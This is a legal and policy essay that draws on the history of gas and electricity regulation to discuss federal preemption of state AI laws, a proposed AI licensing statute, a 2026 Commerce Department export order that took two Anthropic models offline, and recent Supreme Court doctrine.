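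Congress filled the gap for electricity in 1935 and for gas in 1938. The Constitution is less likely to create such a gap today. In 1983 the Supreme Court abandoned the rigid line it had drawn in *Attleboro* and let Arkansas regulate the wholesale rates of a rural cooperative that the federal regulator had declined to regulate. A gap in AI regulation would more probably come from Congress, if it barred the states from acting while no federal agency was ready to regulate.

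### Ohio's pipelines and the Hinshaw Amendment

The federal law that filled this gap created the opposite problem, because it also covered companies that a state already regulated. The East Ohio Gas Company operated only in Ohio and sold gas only to consumers there, who numbered more than half a million. The state had regulated it since 1911. But most of its gas came from other states and flowed through at least 650 miles of the company's own high-pressure pipes before reaching local mains. The FPC ordered the company to keep accounts and file reports in the federal form.

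In *FPC v. East Ohio Gas* (1950), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the order 5–2. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the Natural Gas Act covered the interstate "transportation" of gas without qualification, and that gas from Texas was still on an interstate journey when it entered East Ohio's pipes. The Act's exemption for "local distribution" began only where the pressure dropped and the gas entered a town's mains. Black acknowledged that it might have been wiser to exempt companies operating in a single state, but said Congress had not done so.

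Ohio's utility commission took East Ohio's side, which is unusual for a regulator. Justice Robert Jackson, dissenting, thought this showed something was wrong. The states had asked Congress to regulate the one price they couldn't control, the price of gas arriving at the state line. East Ohio might now have to keep two sets of books, because the federal accounting rules conflicted with Ohio's. Jackson wrote that the FPC wanted the Court "to create a gap in order to make room for federal power". He counted 43 pending cases in which the FPC was making the same claim.

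Congress sided with Jackson four years later. The Hinshaw Amendment of 1954, now section 1(c) of the Natural Gas Act in the U.S. Code's *Title 15*, exempts a company and its facilities on three conditions:

1. The company receives the gas from someone else, inside the state or at its border.
2. All of that gas is ultimately consumed in the state.
3. A state commission regulates the company's rates and service.

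A state commission can prove the third condition by certifying that it has jurisdiction over the company and "is exercising such jurisdiction". The certificate is conclusive, so federal officials can't challenge it by arguing that the state regulates badly. But it doesn't settle the second condition. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *18 CFR 152* (2019), the applicant itself must show that all its out-of-state gas is and will be consumed in the state.

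The third condition prevents a gap in regulation. Most of the exemptions described so far depend on what a company is or does, but this one also requires another regulator to be at work. FERC (2020) refused to postpone its decision on Westmoreland, a Pennsylvania company, until the state had worked out whether it had jurisdiction, but said that the company might become exempt if the state did step in. Westmoreland therefore had a federal regulator in the meantime. A company's size does not affect whether it qualifies. According to a Justice Department brief, the exemption has covered even Pacific Gas & Electric, one of the country's largest utilities.

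The second condition has caused more trouble. Questar, a Utah gas company, had an exempt pipeline in the south of the state. An association of towns wanted to pipe gas from it at Hildale, Utah, through a corner of Arizona to Kanab, Utah. FERC ruled that Questar would lose its exemption. All the gas would be burned in Utah, but it would leave the state's control on the way. The towns lost in the D.C. Circuit's *Intermountain Municipal Gas Agency v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2003), mainly because they had not raised their best arguments with FERC in time. The judges added that FERC's reading might well be reasonable anyway.

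Questar had firmly refused to provide any service that would bring it under FERC's jurisdiction, preferring to leave customers unserved. Yet the consequences would have been fairly mild. A Hinshaw pipeline can get a certificate for its interstate business, and FERC's *Interstate vs. Intrastate Pipelines* explains that the pipeline comes under limited federal oversight for that service.

### Utilities that cut their own wires

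The electricity law has no Hinshaw Amendment, and federal authority under it depends on where the current goes. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Power Commission v. Florida Power & Light Co* (1972) shows that even a little current crossing state lines can bring a company under that authority. All of Florida Power & Light's equipment was in Florida, and none of its lines touched those of an out-of-state company. But it exchanged power with a neighbor, Florida Power Corporation, which exchanged power with a utility in Georgia.

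The FPC argued that electricity from different sources mixes at a junction, like streams entering a reservoir. If Florida Power & Light's electricity flowed into the junction while other electricity left it for Georgia, some of the company's power must have crossed the border. Meter readings at selected hours over four months showed five such occasions, and 42 in the other direction. Florida Power & Light replied that its power went to the nearest users and never reached Georgia, and nobody could trace the electrons to check. The Court accepted the FPC's expert evidence by four votes to two. Congress had set no minimum quantity, so any amount was enough for federal jurisdiction. The case had taken almost four years at the commission and four more in the courts. Justice William O. Douglas wrote in dissent that the whole dispute was about which accounting rules the company should follow.

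Both the majority and Douglas predicted that utilities would change their connections to avoid federal regulation. The majority feared that utilities would make their connections needlessly complicated if the FPC had to trace each flow of power. Douglas feared that they would cut useful connections under the majority's rule. He noted that the rule would leave only the private utilities in Texas, which were isolated from the rest of the country, outside federal regulation.

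Utilities had been avoiding interstate connections to escape federal regulation since the 1930s. *Connecting Past and Future* (Cohn, 2022) describes a Connecticut company that cut nearly all its out-of-state connections two days before the federal law took effect. Houston Lighting & Power, which became an independent company in 1943, also avoided interstate commerce. It had a favorable agreement with the city of Houston and no state regulator, because Texas did not regulate electric utilities statewide until 1975. Cohn stresses that these were business decisions by individual companies and that some Texas utilities kept their interstate links. Federal regulation added to utilities' expenses. The president of a Utah utility told a Senate committee in 1965 that federal review of rates his state had already approved took 25 months and cost $164,000 in lost revenue and expenses. The Federal Power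 Commission then reached the same result as the state.

Central and South West Corporation had the opposite problem. It owned utilities in Texas and Oklahoma, and federal law required holding companies like it to connect their subsidiaries into a single system. The other Texas companies had an understanding that nobody would connect across state lines, according to an episode of the R Street Institute's *The Midnight Connection*. In May 1976, a Central and South West subsidiary secretly threw a switch and sent power to Oklahoma for a few hours (The Texas Tribune, 2011).

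Every utility connected to that subsidiary was now in interstate commerce under the reasoning of the Florida case. KERA News (2022) reports that Houston Lighting & Power and another large company, Texas Utilities, disconnected from the rest of the Texas grid, while San Antonio and Austin stayed linked. The Public Utility Commission of Texas received a complaint that customers had lost economical, reliable and safe service, with a request to restore the grid to the way it had been on May 3. Douglas's prediction had come true in four years.

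The utilities settled the dispute while it was pending before FERC and the NRC. The NRC was involved because nuclear plants needed an antitrust review. According to an NRC document, the settlement provided for two direct-current lines between Texas and the neighboring grid. Cohn explains that regulators don't treat such lines as connections that support interstate trade, so power can cross the state line without triggering federal rate regulation. Federal reliability standards still apply in Texas.

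The electricity law let a company avoid federal regulation just by changing its wiring, and it did not require states to regulate companies that did so. This allowed Houston's utility to operate for 40 years under city regulation alone. An AI statute could accidentally create the same incentive to avoid federal jurisdiction. If a small developer came under that jurisdiction whenever it shared computing power or warnings about security threats with a licensed company, some developers would stop sharing.

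Data centers have reopened the question of where federal authority over electricity ends. In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked FERC to consider regulating how customers that use more than 20 megawatts connect to interstate transmission lines. The Federal Power Act gives FERC authority over interstate transmission but not local distribution, and states have generally controlled how retail customers connect. A data center attached to an interstate line is also a retail customer, so both FERC and the state could claim authority over its connection. That December, in a narrower dispute, FERC ordered PJM, which operates the grid in all or part of 13 states, to write rules for data centers located beside power plants. FERC claimed authority over the transmission service and left retail sales to the states.

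### What the states require of AI developers

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Developers above both of its thresholds, 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue, must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Every developer above the computing threshold must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

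New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Before signing it, the governor negotiated changes to the version passed in June 2025 that brought it closer to SB 53. Its thresholds are similar to SB 53's, but it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeated violations, and the state's financial regulator gets a new office to oversee developers. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits starting in 2028.

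Two other California bills concern the people who check developers' work. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enroll with a state agency before doing business, starting in 2027. The 2025 version of SB 813 would let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and would give certified developers a defense in lawsuits over harm.

The laws in California, New York and Illinois don't require a license. A federal license could coexist with all the duties they impose, so Congress has to decide which of those duties to displace and why.

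### Arguments for and against preemption

The main argument for a single national law is the one the Court made in *Attleboro*. A developer in San Francisco offers the same model to customers in every state, so any state that changes how the company builds it changes the product for everyone. Each state will also give the most weight to its own residents' interests. California gets jobs and tax revenue from the developers, while most other states only have users. Federal officials can also see classified intelligence about foreign hackers, which a state emergency office usually can't.

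Supporters of preemption also point to the cost of complying with 50 laws. That cost depends on how the laws differ. A company can meet both California's 15-day deadline and New York's 72-hour deadline by always reporting within 72 hours, or sooner in an emergency. Complying is much harder if one state requires something that another forbids, or if each state counts training computation in its own way. East Ohio complained that federal accounting would cost it $1.5 million to $2 million. The FPC called this considerably exaggerated, and a legislature should be equally cautious with developers' estimates.

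The case for leaving the states alone rests partly on experience. Jackson pointed out in *East Ohio* that states regulated utilities long before Congress did, and that nearly all the methods of utility regulation came from their experiments. States have also acted first on frontier AI, where the binding rules on incident reports and audits are so far state rules. If a federal agency is slow, short of money or too close to the industry, state law may be the only law that anyone enforces.

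Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, takes a middle position. It accepts federal preemption of state law for specific functions, such as testing models for catastrophic risk and accrediting evaluators, but wants states to keep everything else, including lawsuits for damages. It also wants courts to resolve any ambiguity in favor of the states.

A licensing statute should list the state laws it displaces, because judges can find preemption that Congress never spelled out, and leaving the question to them can lead to decades of litigation. Kansas once ordered pipelines to take gas evenly from all the wells they were connected to, so that no producer lost out. In *Northern Natural Gas v. Kansas* (1963), the U.S. Supreme Court struck the order down, even though it didn't set a price or contradict any Federal Power Commission rule. The Court held that federal regulation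 of wholesale gas left no room for state orders aimed at the pipelines buying it, because such orders could later conflict with federal rules. The Court has since left the states more room. In 2015 it allowed businesses to sue pipelines under state antitrust law for manipulating gas prices, even though the manipulation also affected the wholesale prices that FERC regulates.

### Barring the states before the federal system works

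In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws, with no federal safety rules to replace them, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to one. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, although an executive order can't displace a state law by itself.

Even a bill that creates a federal license on the same day it bars state laws can leave a gap. Suppose the bill takes effect on January 1, 2028. The agency must hire staff, propose rules, consider comments and defend itself in court, and its rule on incident reports takes effect on July 1, 2030. If thieves steal a developer's model in 2029, none of these laws would require the company to tell a regulator, because the California and New York duties no longer apply and the federal duty has not begun. The states couldn't pass emergency laws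 to cover the 30 months, because Congress has barred them from doing so.

The 30-month assumption is not pessimistic. The dispute over whether Florida Power & Light had to follow federal accounting rules took eight years to resolve, even though the FPC already had rules and staff when the case began. In the Kansas case, the Court denied that its decision would create a gap in regulation, because the FPC could consider conservation itself. That reasoning would not apply to a new AI agency until it was operating.

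Defenders of immediate preemption say companies shouldn't have to build one system for state laws and then another for the federal one. This objection is weaker because the largest developers already comply with California's laws. Defenders also worry that states would rush to pass new laws before the federal rules took effect. Congress could limit the patchwork of state laws by blocking new ones for a fixed period while leaving existing ones in force.

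The order also affects what companies lobby for. If the states are barred from regulating first, developers go unregulated until the agency finishes its rules, which gives them a reason to prolong the process with objections and lawsuits. If state laws last until the federal rules work, developers who dislike the patchwork of state laws have a reason to help the agency finish.

ARI would let the states keep their full authority until Congress "enacts and implements a truly strong federal framework". The word "implements" is important because it means that passing a law would not be enough to end the states' authority. But a court can't easily decide whether a framework is "truly strong". The states' authority, like a research exemption, should therefore end with an event that outsiders can see.

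### A Hinshaw clause for AI

Congress couldn't copy the Hinshaw Amendment unchanged into an AI law. The amendment works because the pipeline, its customers and its regulator are all in one state. If Ohio regulates East Ohio Gas badly, the people who suffer can vote in Ohio. A frontier model on the internet has users everywhere and could do harm anywhere, so no developer would meet the condition that everything is consumed in one state. Only the third condition, that another regulator is actually overseeing the company, is worth keeping.

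Under the proposed statute, a state law on frontier developers would stay in force until the agency certifies that its own rule on the same duty is in effect and that it is enforcing the rule. The federal rule would then replace state laws on that duty. For incident reports and audits, however, a developer would follow its home state's rule instead of the federal one if a state agency certifies every year that it has the power to enforce the state's rule and is doing so, and the federal agency finds that rule at least as strict as its own. If a court blocks the federal rule, or finds at a state's request that the agency has stopped enforcing it, state laws on that duty would apply again. Developers would still need the federal license and have to obey stop orders, and the statute would not prevent anyone from suing for damages under state law.

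"Home state" would mean the state where the developer has its main office. Subsection (a) applies the Hinshaw principle in reverse, since the states give way only once the federal agency is regulating, and only one duty at a time. If the agency finishes its rule on incident reports in 2030 and its rule on audits in 2032, Illinois's audits continue until 2032. If the agency certifies too early, under pressure from the industry or the White House, a state could challenge the certificate in court. If the agency never certifies anything, the state laws remain in force.

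Unlike the state's certificate in gas regulation, the one in subsection (b) is not conclusive. A federal official has to compare the state and federal rules, because California's regulators would be vouching for companies whose mistakes could hurt people in Ohio. SB 53 already has a provision that works in the other direction. California's emergency office may designate a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as the state's, and a developer may then follow the federal rule instead.

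Only the home state can displace the federal rule, because otherwise a developer might have to follow several certified state rules at once. As a result, New York could no longer apply its 72-hour deadline to companies based in California once a federal rule on incidents was in operation. A Congress that wanted complete uniformity could delete subsection (b) and keep the rest. With (b) in place, a developer might move its main office to a state with more lenient regulators, much as the Texas utilities rearranged their wires, but it would gain little because that state's rule would still have to be at least as strict as the federal one.

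## Using an existing statute: the June 2026 export order against Anthropic

The clauses drafted so far all assume that Congress will pass a new law. In June 2026 the Trump administration used existing export law to take two frontier models off the market just after Anthropic had released them.

### From the executive order to the withdrawal

On June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on voluntary previews of new models. Agencies led by the National Security Agency (NSA) had 60 days to develop classified tests of a model's hacking abilities, and the NSA's director would decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". As the law firm Ropes & Gray explains, a developer could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" received it. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing,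 preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed a license requirement on two Anthropic models. Mythos 5 was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic shared it only with selected partners, while Fable 5, a version with more safeguards, was open to the public. Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that made Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Anthropic received the department's letter at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. The letter barred foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic's own employees, from accessing either model without a license. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.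 Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply and couldn't check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

On June 26 Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, but Fable 5 stayed offline. He wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

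The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch until the government asked for a limited one. The administration approved a broad launch on July 8, according to an Axios report cited in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

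Lutnick withdrew Anthropic's license requirement by letter on June 30, after 18 days. Anthropic had promised to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. In the letter, Lutnick reserved the right to impose the requirement again "should circumstances change" or should Anthropic break its promises. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer suing over the order, points out that he set no criteria for reimposing it and offered no hearing or appeal.

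The administration declined to publish the voluntary framework that it reportedly finished in August, so the public can't compare its terms with what the government asked of Anthropic and OpenAI in June.

### The legal theory

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, usually publishes a list of the items it controls. But it can also privately notify one company that it now needs a license for a particular export. Lawyers call this notice an "is informed" letter. It takes effect immediately, without the public comments that a new regulation normally requires. BIS sent one to Nvidia in August 2022 about sales of certain chips to China and Russia, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*.

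Lutnick cited two provisions, which the law firm analysis in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries.

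On this theory, the model is a technology, a foreigner's use of it is an export, and the danger that Chinese or Russian intelligence will use it for hacking justifies requiring a license. According to Mayer Brown, Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. Treating access to a model as an export was also new.

Model weights would have been an easier target for the order. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, put some of them on the control list. By June 2026 the Trump administration had stopped enforcing the rule but had not rescinded it, although commentators wrote at the time that it had. The formal rescission took effect on November 19, 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). A control on weights would have had little effect on ordinary customers,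 because the weights never leave Anthropic's servers. Rozenshtein notes that it would mainly have affected the company's foreign employees, some of whom might have been needed to fix the jailbreak.

### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Export law covers more than shipping goods abroad. If an engineer in Texas shows controlled blueprints to a visiting Russian colleague, the law treats this as an export to Russia. The regulations call this a "deemed export", defined as the release of technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. The question is whether Anthropic releases a model by letting someone use it.

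Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that this would be "a considerable stretch". A customer types a question and receives an answer without seeing the model's weights, design or source code. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to a technology is not a release if the access doesn't reveal the technology.

The government's best reply is to point to distillation, in which someone asks a model a great many questions and uses the answers to train another model. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do this to its models, so it can hardly claim that answers reveal nothing. But the regulations already exclude object code, the version of an ordinary program that a computer runs, from the rule on deemed exports, even though a patient engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility doesn't make sharing object code a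 release, it is hard to see why distillation should make every conversation with a model a release.

Rozenshtein offers the government a better argument. Export law defines technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and a model's answer might be such information. If Fable 5 wrote code that a user in Moscow needed for a controlled hacking tool, sending the code could be an export, whereas helping a user in Montreal draft a lease would send nothing controlled out of the country. Lutnick's letter covered both users because it named the models and not any type of answer. Mayer Brown points out that the letter also didn't identify the controlled items that the models would help develop or use.

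A ban on all access could still be defensible as a precaution if Anthropic couldn't reliably block the dangerous answers. The two sides' disagreement about the jailbreak therefore matters to the legal question as well as to the policy.

### Cloud computing and the Remote Access Security Act

In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS took the position that using software in the cloud is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. The opinions were still on its website in June 2026. The government could argue that they concerned ordinary software, and that a model able to write cyberweapons provides something quite different. It could also change its position. But companies had built international businesses in reliance on those opinions, and a private letter to one company is a poor way to announce a new policy.

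Congress had been considering the same question. In December 2025 a Republican and a Democratic senator introduced the Remote Access Security Act. *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (Office of Senator McCormick, 2025) states that the 2018 Act "does not explicitly address remote access". The House passed its own version by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026. A pending bill is weak evidence that an agency lacks a power, since legislators sometimes confirm powers an agency already has. This bill is stronger evidence because BIS had supported it, apparently believing it needed the authority, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

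The two versions would have affected the June letter differently. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* covers a foreign person's access over a network to any item under US export jurisdiction, if the Commerce Secretary determines that its use could pose a serious risk. That would have settled most of the argument about prompts, although Commerce would still have had to show that the model was such an item. The U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) covers only items on the published control list, and only access through "cloud infrastructure" (roughly, rented computing power). The user must also be connected with one of a few named countries, such as China. A Canadian asking Fable 5 a question would not meet at least two of the Senate version's conditions.

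Neither version would have made the process more open. Both require the Secretary to keep Congress informed of planned regulations on remote access, but the Secretary could argue that a letter to one company is not a regulation. The bill will lapse in early January unless the Senate acts.

BIS went ahead without it. Since November 19, a new rule has required a license for advanced chips going to data centers that supply more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has authority for all of the rule. But BIS named the countries, stated a threshold and invited public comments, none of which it did in the June letter. The rule regulates access to chips, so it leaves unsettled whether answering a prompt is an export.

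### Every foreign national, and no public process

Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in listed countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but Lutnick used it to restrict every foreign national. "Is informed" letters were routine in the chip trade, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls this letter's breadth "unprecedented".

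The defense of extending the ban to Canadians has to rest on the risk of diversion. A Russian intelligence officer can open an account from Toronto, so a ban limited to Russia would be easy to evade. That is a fair point, but the officer could also pretend to be American, so the same argument would justify cutting off every American. A law about exports can't openly require that, although Anthropic's shutdown had that effect in practice.

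The other provision, section 4817, isn't limited to those countries, but it requires Commerce to follow a procedure. On June 18, two Democratic and two Republican House members asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that, in their reading, the section requires before Commerce controls an emerging technology. In their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they also asked what evidence he had of a military intelligence use and whether other developers' models had the same capability.

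Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, partly answered this at a House hearing in July, when he said that "is informed" letters don't need the interagency review that license applications go through (S&P Global, 2026). That may be enough for section 744.22, but it doesn't explain why Commerce could skip the procedure in section 4817. The word "interim" in section 4817 helps the government, since it suggests that a control can come before the full process is complete. Even so, Commerce seems to have relied on section 744.22 to act quickly and on section 4817 to act broadly, and a judge might not have allowed the combination.

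### The government's case on security

The government's case is stronger on danger than on the wording of the law. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that the jailbreak could make a cyberweapon work. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only after the company refused. A senior official accused Anthropic of "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Mayer Brown is skeptical about the law but accepts that the models' reported abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services.

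Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and exposed a few minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could find. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Their criticism is strongest on the choice of target, because restricting one model does little good if attackers can use another. The case against acting at all is weaker, because a jailbreak that exposes minor flaws one week might expose serious ones the next, and if officials wait for proof, it may come only after an attack has disabled a hospital's computers.

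Kessler told the hearing that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests frontier models. His answer doesn't show what CAISI had found by June 12.

The order did produce a safety improvement. By June 30 Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the jailbreak in more than 99 percent of cases, and CAISI had tested the safeguards. No one can know whether the company would have done this as quickly without the order. Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible" three days after the letter, before Bloomberg had published its text. That assessment seems right for a control on weights or on particular dangerous answers, but Lutnick's order was much broader, and its legal basis was probably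 too weak to survive a determined challenge.

### A lawsuit without a ruling

Anthropic didn't sue over the order, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its product on Fable 5. On June 23 it filed *Legion LegalTech v. United States*, asking a federal court in Washington to strike down the order. It argued, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act and that Fable 5's answers were "informational materials", which a separate statute on emergency economic powers protects from government control.

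Legion dropped the case once it regained access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. No court has ruled on the order. A judge would have had to interpret the 2018 Act without deferring to BIS, and might have asked whether Congress had clearly granted so large a power (the major questions doctrine).

Anthropic did win a different case against the government. In February and March the administration had declared the company a supply-chain risk, told federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defense contractors from doing any business with it. Judge Rita Lin struck down the designation in August. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) says of the evidence behind the government's actions that "[t]he record is slim." Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's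 Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that she found the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. Her ruling did not address whether the export order was lawful, but it suggests that Commerce would have needed to do more in court than invoke national security.

### Whether this is licensing

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the result "de facto licensing" and says it contradicts the June 2 order. The contradiction is more political than legal, because Section 3(c) says only that "this section" doesn't authorize mandatory licensing, and Lutnick relied on a different law.

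For 18 days Anthropic was subject to a true license requirement, but in practice it worked as a stop order. Nobody outside the government knew what an applicant would have to prove to get a license. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that the public learned of the decision from Anthropic, that no developer could have seen it coming, and that the government didn't treat similar models alike. A licensing statute would normally address all of these problems by publishing its test in advance and applying it to everyone.

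OpenAI's case is closer to a negotiation. The government asked for a limited release two weeks after it had forced Anthropic to shut down two models, so OpenAI had good reason to agree. Kessler has since told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary path. In October, Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, also said that export controls could keep AI companies in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

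"De facto licensing" fairly describes the choice facing a company with a powerful new model, but it overstates how systematic the process is. The public record of June and July consists of one order and one request, with no published standard or deadline for a decision. Export law also generally doesn't cover software that anyone can freely download, so a developer that publishes its weights may escape it altogether, even though that is where a license would matter most.

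If Congress wants officials to be able to act within hours, it should give them that power directly. This clause could be added to the statute drafted in earlier sections:

> The agency may order a developer to suspend access to a model for up to 21 days if it finds in writing that continued access is likely to cause catastrophic harm. It must tell the developer what evidence it has and what change would end the suspension. It must treat other models with the same capability the same way, or explain why not. It may extend the order only after a hearing, and the developer may appeal to a court at any time.

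The clause doesn't mention nationality, so the agency could act on a danger to American computers without having to present it as an export problem. The limit is 21 days because Anthropic and CAISI needed 18 days to fix and test the safeguards. Some evidence will be classified, and the agency could show it to company staff with security clearances.

### Other statutes the government could use

In about 2024, while President Biden's executive order on AI was still in force, LawAI surveyed existing statutes and concluded that they could not support a full licensing system for frontier AI. It listed several laws that could support part of one. It also rated new uses of export controls as likely, which proved correct.

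| Law | How it could work like a license | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | The president allocates scarce chips only to developers that meet safety conditions | No president has used the allocation power since the Cold War |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Developers need a safety review before selling access to foreigners | It requires an emergency that comes largely from abroad, and exempts "informational materials" |
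| Communications Act, section 606(c) | The president closes data centers in an emergency | It covers radio-emitting devices that could aid navigation, and no president has used it |
| Federal procurement law | Government contractors must pass a review before releasing a model | Companies can avoid it by refusing federal money |
| Federal Trade Commission Act, section 5 | The commission sues over unfair practices and settles for audits | It works case by case and exists to protect consumers |
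| Atomic Energy Act | Developers need a permit for models that could produce nuclear weapons secrets | It covers only nuclear information and might violate the First Amendment |

LawAI thought the other laws on its list, including copyright law and the statutes on biological and chemical weapons, were unlikely to be used for direct licensing. The committee that reviews foreign investment can block a Chinese company from buying an American AI developer, but it has no authority over what an American-owned developer releases.

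The Defense Production Act has the most relevant history. President Biden used section 705 of the Act, which lets the government collect information, to make developers report on their training runs and safety tests. Critics said the Act was meant to increase production, not restrict it. LawAI found that argument weak, but noted that the government had mostly used section 705 for occasional industry surveys and never for permanent reporting. The version of the Act that LawAI describes was due to expire in September 2025, so the powers now available depend on what Congress has renewed.

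Conditions on federal contracts look the most practical, because courts generally accept them if they are reasonably closely related to efficient purchasing. LawAI suggested that the government could also reach companies that take no federal money by forbidding its contractors to deal with any developer that ignores the safety conditions, and thought this would probably hold up in court. The Pentagon put the same kind of pressure on Anthropic by banning contractors from doing business with it, but Judge Lin struck down the ban. A published condition that applied to every developer would be much more likely to survive in court than a punishment aimed at a single company.

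## Checking the design against the courts

The Commerce Department withdrew its June order before any judge could rule on it. A permanent licensing agency can't count on avoiding a ruling, because somebody will sue over its first rule, license denial or fine. Since 2022, the Supreme Court has changed much of the law that would decide those suits, and some clauses that worked in older regulatory statutes are no longer safe to copy.

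### Who decides what the statute means

For forty years, when a statute was ambiguous, federal judges accepted any reasonable reading by the agency that administered it. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). It held that the Administrative Procedure Act requires judges to decide for themselves what a statute means, and that they may not defer to an agency just because the text is unclear.

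Suppose an AI statute requires a license to "release" a model, and the agency decides that internal use counts as release. The agency would now have to persuade a judge that this is the best reading of the statute, whereas before 2024 a reasonable reading was enough.

Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still give an agency some choice by expressly telling it in the statute to define a term or fill in details. A judge then checks only that the agency stayed within its limits and gave sensible reasons. The threshold clause drafted earlier delegates in this way by letting the agency move the number by rule between stated bounds. For minor terms, the drafter only has to add "as the agency defines by rule". Using those words for "frontier model" itself, with no bounds, would invite the objection discussed next.

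### The major questions doctrine

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of great economic and political significance must show that Congress clearly granted it. A leading early case is *FDA v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (2000). The FDA regulated drugs and devices, which its statute defined to include products intended to affect "the structure or any function of the body". In 1996 it concluded that nicotine met this definition and began to regulate cigarettes.

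The Supreme Court ruled against the FDA by five votes to four. The agency had told Congress for decades that it had no power to regulate tobacco, and Congress had meanwhile passed six tobacco laws without giving it that power. The majority also thought that the FDA's statute would have forced it to ban cigarettes as unsafe, which Congress plainly did not want.

Congress gave the FDA authority over tobacco in 2009, thirteen years after the agency first claimed it. The Tobacco Control Act names cigarettes and several other products, requires the FDA's permission before a new tobacco product goes on sale, and forbids the agency to ban cigarettes altogether. It also lets the FDA extend the Act by rule to other tobacco products. The agency did this in 2016 for e-cigarettes, which had barely reached the American market when Congress wrote the law. The Act is a good model for an AI licensing law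 because it names what it covers, creates the license, limits the agency's power and provides for products not yet invented.

In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the EPA relied on its authority to choose the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants. The Supreme Court held that this authority did not allow the agency to move the whole country away from coal.

In the most recent major case, *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorize tariffs. The Act lets the president "regulate" importation during an emergency, and President Trump had used it to tax goods from nearly every country. Of the six justices in the majority, only Chief Justice John Roberts and Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett relied on the major questions doctrine. Justices Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor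 and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough.

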